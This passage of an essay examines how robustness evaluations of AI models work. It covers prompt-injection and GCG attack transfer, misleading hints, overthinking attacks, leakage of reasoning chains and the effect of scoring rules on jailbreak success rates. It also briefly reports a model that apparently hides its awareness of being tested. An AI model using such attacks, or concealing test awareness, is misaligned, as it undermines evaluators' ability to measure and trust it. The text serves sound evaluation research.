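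*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) avoids the problem of failed searches by including only tasks where the attack had worked on its source model, Qwen3-4B. The attack strings were meant to make an AI agent follow instructions planted in its data. They worked 24% to 30% of the time on the much larger Qwen3-235B, and about 22% of the time on its reasoning version. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in 2025, they worked less than 2% of the time. The highest success rate outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

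A low figure like this doesn't show that GPT-5 is robust, because a search using GPT-5's own weights might find other harmful strings.

Transfer also depends on the choice of substitute model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) compares attacks from a public competition across many models. The 44 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Of the attacks that succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attack that succeeds against a more robust model is more likely to work elsewhere. Attackers who need gradients usually have to start from an open model, and the open models in this competition were among the easier ones to attack.

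The competition also shows that transfer rates shouldn't be judged against 100%, because attacks didn't always work when the researchers reran them on the same model. In the Claude and GPT families, these repeats succeeded at least 50% of the time.

### Readable text on other models

Readable misleading text seems to carry over better than gibberish. Rajeev and colleagues built CatAttack on DeepSeek V3, then used it on other models. *Seirênes* (2026) tested closed models on harder problems. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model to write misleading hints for maths problems, then gave Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 one hint per problem. Both models became less accurate on all seven benchmarks. Gemini's accuracy fell by 10.0 points on problems from the 2026 AIME competition and by 12.9 points on IMO-Bench, another set of competition problems. In the replies the researchers read,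 the models often accepted a false premise from the hint and built on it.

*The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) describes attacks that add a true but misleading sentence. In one version, the attacker tests up to ten candidate sentences on the target and picks from them. In another, the attacker chooses a sentence without feedback from the target. This version still caused substantial errors in both open and closed models.

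A misleading argument probably transfers to other models because any model that understands the language can follow it. The effect of a gibberish string depends more on how a particular model represents its tokens. Someone testing a closed model for reasoning errors may therefore learn more from readable attacks built without gradients than from GCG strings built on an open model.

An open model's overall score is also a poor substitute for testing the closed model. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies the same 13 kinds of change to AIME problems for every model. Accuracy fell by an average of 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, while most closed models held up well. The open models are probably much smaller, which may matter more than whether their weights are public. One closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, dropped by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer the altered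 questions.

### Longer replies on other models

Attacks that make a model write more may transfer more easily than attacks that make it take a specific action. Si and colleagues used GCG to build suffixes on two small DeepSeek models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, then tried them on four larger models. The table shows the average number of tokens per reply on GSM8K.

| Tested on | No suffix | Suffix built on the Llama model | Suffix built on the Qwen model |
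|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 456 | 753 (+65%) | 1,103 (+142%) |
| o3-mini | 385 | 630 (+64%) | 982 (+155%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,269 | 1,182 (−7%) | 1,528 (+20%) |
| QwQ-32B | 2,149 | 1,992 (−7%) | 2,806 (+31%) |

Accuracy changed by no more than four points in any of these tests. Si and colleagues say that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B share Qwen's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and think this is why the Qwen suffixes worked better on those two models. This can't be the whole explanation, since the largest relative increases were in o1-mini and o3-mini, which use OpenAI's tokenizer.

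The transfer test has no control with random suffixes. A model may write more only because it discusses the ten strange tokens at the end of a question, in which case the attacker wouldn't need a gradient to choose them. Each suffix was also tried only on the question it was built for, so the results show transfer between models but don't test transfer between questions.

Attackers can also find transferable inputs without using gradients. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the parts of a problem and keeps the versions that work best. The paper reports that inputs developed on a small open model remained highly effective against large closed ones.

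### Reading the chain of reasoning

A visible chain of reasoning gives an attacker more information, but it's less clear how much this helps the attacker change the answer. Wu and colleagues raised the issue in July 2025. They found that longer reasoning helps models such as QwQ-32B ignore planted instructions, judging only by the final answer.

Longer reasoning made models look much worse when a test counted as a failure if the attacker's content appeared anywhere in the reasoning chain, whatever the final answer was. The robustness of R1-Qwen-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, fell from about 90% at 100 tokens of reasoning to under 20% at 16,000.

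Wu and colleagues explain the fall with a probability argument. Suppose that each token has at least a small chance $p$ of containing what the attacker wants. The chance that it appears somewhere in a chain of $L$ tokens is then

$$P_L \ge 1 - (1-p)^L$$

If the risk per token, $p$, is one in 10,000, the total risk is about 1% for a chain of 100 tokens and 80% for one of 16,000. Even if the risk varies from token to token, the total cannot fall as the chain gets longer, because the earlier tokens stay in the chain.

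The argument is correct about what counts as a failure, but it doesn't show that an attacker who can read the chain has more power to change the answer. A model solving the library problem might write "0.50 × 8 = 5", notice the mistake and finish with the correct answer of six dollars. It would fail a test that scored every step but pass one that scored only the answer. A model that reasons for longer has more chances both to make such mistakes and to correct them.

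Wu and colleagues similarly argue that attackers who plant instructions usually care about the final output, so failures that appear only in the reasoning chain matter less. But when an attacker wants to learn a secret from the prompt, the secret is lost as soon as it appears in a chain the attacker can read. In the test of secret extraction, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness fell by roughly 60% as its chain grew.

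The content of the chain also matters if the model can act before it finishes reasoning. Wu and colleagues told models that they could call outside software during their reasoning, and simulated the calls. As the limit on reasoning rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of attacks that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87%. Hiding the chain from the attacker wouldn't help in this case.

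An attacker could also use a visible chain of thought as feedback, for example by keeping a distracting sentence that made the model hesitate even though its answer was right. Wu and colleagues used simple attacks that didn't do this, so their results don't show how much such feedback would help. To measure it, a tester could run the same adaptive attack twice and let the attacker read the chain in only one of the runs.

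Hiding the chain of thought reduces this risk but does not remove it. In a contest that Wu and colleagues describe, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators of closed models sometimes get more access than customers do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, listed what OpenAI provided for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR could query the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently without some of the usual safeguards, and could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk. The list doesn't include weights, gradients or activations. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

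An evaluator who can query a model and read its written reasoning can run adaptive black-box attacks and check whether an error began in that reasoning. But written reasoning can be hard to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another group with early access, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. OpenAI warns in its documentation that the model might be aware of the tests without revealing it. Casper and colleagues argue for access to activations partly because queries can't settle questions like this.

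Some evaluators can't test the version the public will use. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute could not verify that GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked. OpenAI said its own tests had confirmed that they did.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Evaluators don't have to negotiate access to open models. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, lists METR's 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having no company involvement.

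With the access that METR lists for GPT-5.6 Sol, an evaluator couldn't run GCG or PGD on the model itself and would have to build those attacks on an open substitute. That could work for images, but text strings built on an open model rarely affected the closed models in the 2026 tests. If GPT-5.6 Sol resisted such strings, the evaluator would still know little about how it would fare against an attacker who had its weights.

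## How the choice of attacker changes the verdict

Two testers who use different attackers can disagree about which of two models is more robust, even if neither makes a mistake. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured failure rate depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and how the tester samples. A change in any of the last four can change the failure rate even if the model stays the same.

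### Rankings that reverse

The clearest reversals are in Chen and colleagues' image results. They tested each model on every picture under 50 different patterns of random noise, and separately attacked the pictures with PGD. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each model kept. In the noise columns, a question counts as correct only if the model answered it correctly under all 50 patterns.

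| Model | V\*, noise | V\*, PGD | MMVP, noise | MMVP, PGD | MMStar, noise | MMStar, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (explicit) | 69% | 21% | 74% | 15% | 54% | 33% |
| LVR (latent) | 89% | 0.5% | 83% | 5% | 85% | 18% |
| Monet (latent) | 87% | 5% | 87% | 6% | 86% | 15% |
| SkiLa (latent) | 88% | 9% | 69% | 3% | 64% | 9% |

On V\*, LVR looks more robust than Qwen under noise and far less robust under PGD. The same reversal occurs in eight of the nine comparisons between Qwen and a latent model. The exception is SkiLa on MMVP, which does worse than Qwen under both noise and PGD.

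That exception may be due to chance. SkiLa kept 71 of 103 correct answers under noise and Qwen kept 81 of 109, a gap of five percentage points with a standard error of about six. The exception also disappears if the tester averages over the 50 patterns, since SkiLa then keeps 95.5% and Qwen 91.8%.

Monet also retains 95.5% on that average, but it does much better than SkiLa when a question counts only if the model answers it correctly under all 50 patterns. Each model lost four or five correct answers under a typical pattern, but Monet's failures were on the same 13 or so questions, while SkiLa's were spread over about 32.

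Chen and colleagues used random noise as a control for PGD. They moved every colour value up or down by 4, the most PGD may change it, so the noise is at least as large as PGD's changes but isn't aimed at causing errors. The difference in lost answers shows how much harm the aiming does. Out of 100 questions on V\*, LVR lost 8 correct answers to noise and another 64 to PGD. Qwen lost 13 to noise and another 20 to PGD, though some of those 13 losses may come from random token choices rather than the noise.

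For text, tests with plain sentences and with GCG mostly agree on the order of explicit and latent models but not on the size of the gap. On GSM8K, Llama retains more of its accuracy than CODI in both tests, by 9 points with plain sentences and by 55 under GCG. But if the measure is the share of all questions answered correctly, CODI leads slightly with a plain sentence and trails under GCG, where it scores 4% and Llama scores 25%. The latent models CODI and RoT also switch order on GSM8K, as CODI retains more of its accuracy with plain sentences (64% to 47%) but less under GCG (7% to 17%).

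Kim and colleagues compared TARS with two other ways of training the same small model, testing each on harmful requests. One model learned to reason by imitating written examples, and the other learned by reinforcement learning to answer without reasoning. The model trained on examples was safer than the one without reasoning under the white-box attack GCG, but less safe under the black-box attack PAIR. TARS was the safest under both attacks, which makes its lead more convincing than a lead under only one would be.

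The likely cause is that GCG targeted the first words of each reply. Those words are part of the answer in a model that doesn't reason, but a reasoning model starts with its reasoning and can still finish with a safe answer. When a model marked where its reasoning ended, Kim and colleagues scored only the text after that point, so they counted a reply as safe if its final answer was safe.

The ranking changes again when the attacker alters the reasoning instead of the question. When Zhang and colleagues tried to steer Llama 3 8B towards answering harmful requests, changing the written chain worked 50% of the time, and changing the latent tokens worked 5% of the time. By that test the latent version is more robust, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found with altered questions. But when Zhang and colleagues changed all the generated tokens, they succeeded every time on three of their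 four models, including Llama 3 8B. Changing only the latent tokens had rarely worked because those tokens had little influence on the reply.

### Access is not the only difference

Chen and colleagues' two text tests differ in adaptivity and budget as well as in access. GCG may use any three or five tokens, while the black-box test uses whole sentences that contain a number. GCG also succeeds on a question if any one candidate works, whereas the retained accuracy for the sentences is an average. The rise in the gap from 9 to 55 points therefore can't be attributed to gradients alone.

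*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens this kind of mismatch to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Both figures may be accurate, but their difference doesn't measure which treatment is better. The paper's formal framework leaves out attacks that use a model's weights, though the same objection applies to them. The objection doesn't affect comparisons between two models within the same test.

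A tester could separate the causes with six tests, each of which changes as little as possible from the one before:

1. Put each of the 30 sentences in front of every question and average the results.
2. Use the same replies, but count a question as lost if any sentence breaks it. This changes only the scoring.
3. Replace the sentences with 30 random five-token prefixes, which changes the permitted text.
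4. Try 1,200 random prefixes, which changes the budget.
5. Build a prefix in 30 rounds of 40 random swaps, each time keeping the swap that most favours a wrong answer. This makes the attack adaptive, but the attacker now needs output probabilities.
6. Choose the swaps with the gradient, as GCG does.

The extra damage in the sixth test, compared with the fifth, comes from the gradient. Chen and colleagues ran versions of the first three tests and the last, but not the fourth and fifth, which would show whether a patient outsider could do most of the damage. Their search guided by probabilities did far less damage than PGD, but it covered only images.

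### Baselines that do not match

Of the five latent text models, only CODI and CoLaR have a baseline with the same base model. SIM-CoT and PCCoT are built on GPT-2, which has about a tenth as many parameters as the smallest explicit baseline, so some of the difference between the latent and explicit groups may come from model size or the choice of base model.

Even CODI and Llama differ in more than how they reason. Only CODI was trained narrowly on maths problems, and such training might make a model fragile however it reasons.

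CODI already has a better control, because Shen and colleagues also trained a one-billion-parameter Llama to solve maths problems in writing. The paper that introduced SIM-CoT also includes a control, an explicit GPT-2 baseline, and reports that SIM-CoT did 2.1% better.

Running the same GCG search on these two explicit models would directly test whether narrow training explains CODI's collapse. If the maths-trained Llama also fell to a few per cent, latent reasoning would not be the main cause. If it kept around 60% of its accuracy, as the general-purpose Llama did, narrow training could be ruled out as the main cause.

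Zhang and colleagues tuned latent and explicit versions of the same base models. However, their steering and swapping experiments change the reasoning rather than the question, so they can't settle this.

### Was the attack on explicit models weaker?

The explicit models may have survived partly because 30 rounds was too short a search or because the gradient was a poor guide.

The paper shows the gradient computation in code only for latent models, so it is unclear which written chain, if any, the attack on explicit models used. Because Chen and colleagues have released their code, other researchers can repeat the attack with the gradient taken at several points and report the most damaging version.

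Two results suggest that the search was weak against explicit models. In both, three-token GCG searched through as many as 1,200 prefixes but did slightly less harm than a single plain sentence not fitted to the question. On GSM8K, GCG left Llama with 74% of its original accuracy, while a single sentence left it with 73% on average. On MultiArith, GCG left DeepSeek with 99%, and a single sentence left it with 97%.

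Each of these differences is only about two questions, and a sentence offers more opportunity to distract a model than three tokens do. But GCG did far more damage than a plain sentence against every latent model. Because GCG works so unevenly across models, its results are stronger evidence that CODI is fragile than that Llama is robust.

A stronger attack on Llama could considerably shrink the 55-point gap in retained accuracy between it and CODI, but the ranking of the two models is fairly secure. Llama still answered about 76 of 300 GSM8K questions correctly under five-token GCG, and an attacker would have to make it fail about 68 of those to bring its retained accuracy down to CODI's 7%. CODI also retained less accuracy than Llama when attacked with plain sentences, which involve no gradient.

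### How scoring changes measured success

The scoring rule can change a result as much as the choice of attack does. Tan and colleagues scored the same GCG attacks on harmful requests in two ways. One method counted an attack as successful unless the reply contained a standard refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". The other used GPT-4o to judge whether the reply was harmful.

| Model | Requests | Success by the phrase rule | Success according to GPT-4o |
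|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | General | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Coding | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coding | 80.6% | 63.4% |

On coding requests, Llama is 12 points more robust than Qwen under the phrase rule. When GPT-4o judges the replies, the lead is under three points, which is less than the variation between runs. The phrase rule overstates GCG's success because GCG searches for prompts that make the model open with an agreeable phrase, and a reply that opens that way may contain nothing harmful.

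The choice of rule also affected which attack looked better. Tan and colleagues tried a version of GCG with a more random search. It raised the success rate against Llama on general requests from 68.7% to 73.6% under the phrase rule, but there was no clear improvement when GPT-4o was the judge. They dropped the phrase rule for GPT-OSS-20B because the model's reasoning rarely contains the usual refusals.

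The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported 89% success for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while GCG sampled only one. If each reply had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time.

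Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition without any attack. They sent Llama 2 7B each unaltered request 50 times, with very random sampling, and the model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods, the most successful one had scored 88% on the same requests, though with a different judge. Repeated runs on unaltered inputs are therefore a necessary control here, as they are in maths tests.

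Errors by the judge can also create a difference between equally robust models. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose an attack breaks each of two models half the time, and a judge counts a fraction $t$ of the successful attempts and a fraction $f$ of the failed ones as successes. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$ on the first model, the judge would report a 60% success rate. With $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$ on the second, it would report 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so its overall accuracy does not reveal this error.

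Maths tests avoid most of this because the tester can check the answer against a key. The tester still has to find the final answer in the reply, which an attack can make difficult by disrupting the format. A report should state whether a reply with no readable answer counts as wrong.

### What each kind of test supports

A high success rate doesn't make an attack a good test. Kaur measures the value of a test by how well it separates two hypotheses, here that the model is fragile or that it is robust. Let $q_1$ be the chance that an attack succeeds against a fragile model and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against a robust one. If $n$ independent attacks all fail, the odds that the model is fragile are multiplied by

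$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

In Kaur's illustration, an attack with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$ divides the odds by nine when it fails once. With the same $q_1$ but $q_0 = 0.85$, one failure divides them by only 1.5, and even five failures divide them by less than eight. If the two chances are equal, the result gives no evidence about the model. Soft tokens of unlimited size come close to this case because they would probably break almost any model. GCG separates the latent text models from the explicit ones well, but it puts most of the latent models so close to zero that it can hardly rank them.

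The same approach shows that black-box tests of modest size can support claims about common failures but not about rare ones. If a model answers 520 randomly chosen ordinary questions without an error, the odds that its error rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall about 14-fold, but the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by less than a quarter.

The next table sets out what a tester may conclude from each kind of test.

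| Test | If accuracy falls | If accuracy holds |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise or random tokens | Changes of this kind do harm even when nobody aims them | The model tolerates undirected changes of this size |
| Fixed sentences, averaged | Inputs with such sentences will cause about this many extra errors | Distractions of this kind do little harm |
| Adaptive black-box search | An outsider with this budget can cause errors | This search failed within this budget |
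| Attack transferred from an open model | An outsider can cause errors with few queries | Very little, since the open model may be a poor substitute |
| White-box search over text or pixels | Harmful inputs exist, and someone with the weights can find them | This search failed, which is informative only if the tester has checked that it works |
| Soft tokens or altered hidden states | The altered vectors can affect the answer | Little about attacks through ordinary input |

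The importance of a fall in accuracy can depend on whether the model's weights are public. A company that keeps its weights private might reasonably release a model that fails only under white-box attack, if adaptive black-box and transfer attacks have been tried without success. That reasoning doesn't apply to a company that publishes its weights, because anyone can then run a white-box attack.

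### What a report should disclose

A robustness report needs to state the attacker's access, whether the attack adapts to the model and the question, the budget, the permitted changes, the scoring rule and the controls. The budget should cover computation as well as queries. If the tester kept the best of several runs, the budget should include all of them. The scoring rule should say which questions count, whether the score is an average or a worst case, and who or what judged the answers. If a language model judged them, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting its error rates separately for each target model and attack.

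Useful controls include repeated runs on unaltered questions, random changes of the same size, and an explicit model with the same base and training. Publishing the result of every attempt on every question would also help, because readers could then calculate both the average and the worst case. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't correct a mismatched comparison because the original team didn't keep such detailed records.

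The following example applies these rules to the white-box test of CODI by Chen and colleagues.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can someone with CODI's weights make it fail on GSM8K problems that it would otherwise solve? |
| Access | Weights and gradients, but the attacker can change only the input |
| Adaptivity | A new prefix for each question, aimed at a chosen wrong answer |
| Budget | Up to 30 rounds of 40 candidates per question, in each of three separate runs |
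| Permitted changes | Five tokens in front of the question; a second model judged that none of the successful prefixes could change the right answer |
| Scoring | Share of 300 questions answered correctly, averaged over the three runs; the search stops at the first wrong answer |
| Result | 56.0% without an attack and 3.9% under attack, or 7% retained |
| Controls | Plain sentences: 64% retained on average. Llama, the base model, under the same attack: 62% retained |
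| Missing controls | Llama trained on maths with written steps; a search of equal size without gradients |
| Conclusion | CODI is not robust against an attacker who has its weights. The test doesn't show how well an adaptive outsider would do, or that latent reasoning is the cause |

The short search doesn't weaken this conclusion, because a longer one could only lower the 3.9%. The Llama result from the same experiment calls for more caution, because its 62% is only an upper limit. The search made Llama fail on 38% of the questions it had solved, but this doesn't show that Llama withstands white-box attacks on the rest.
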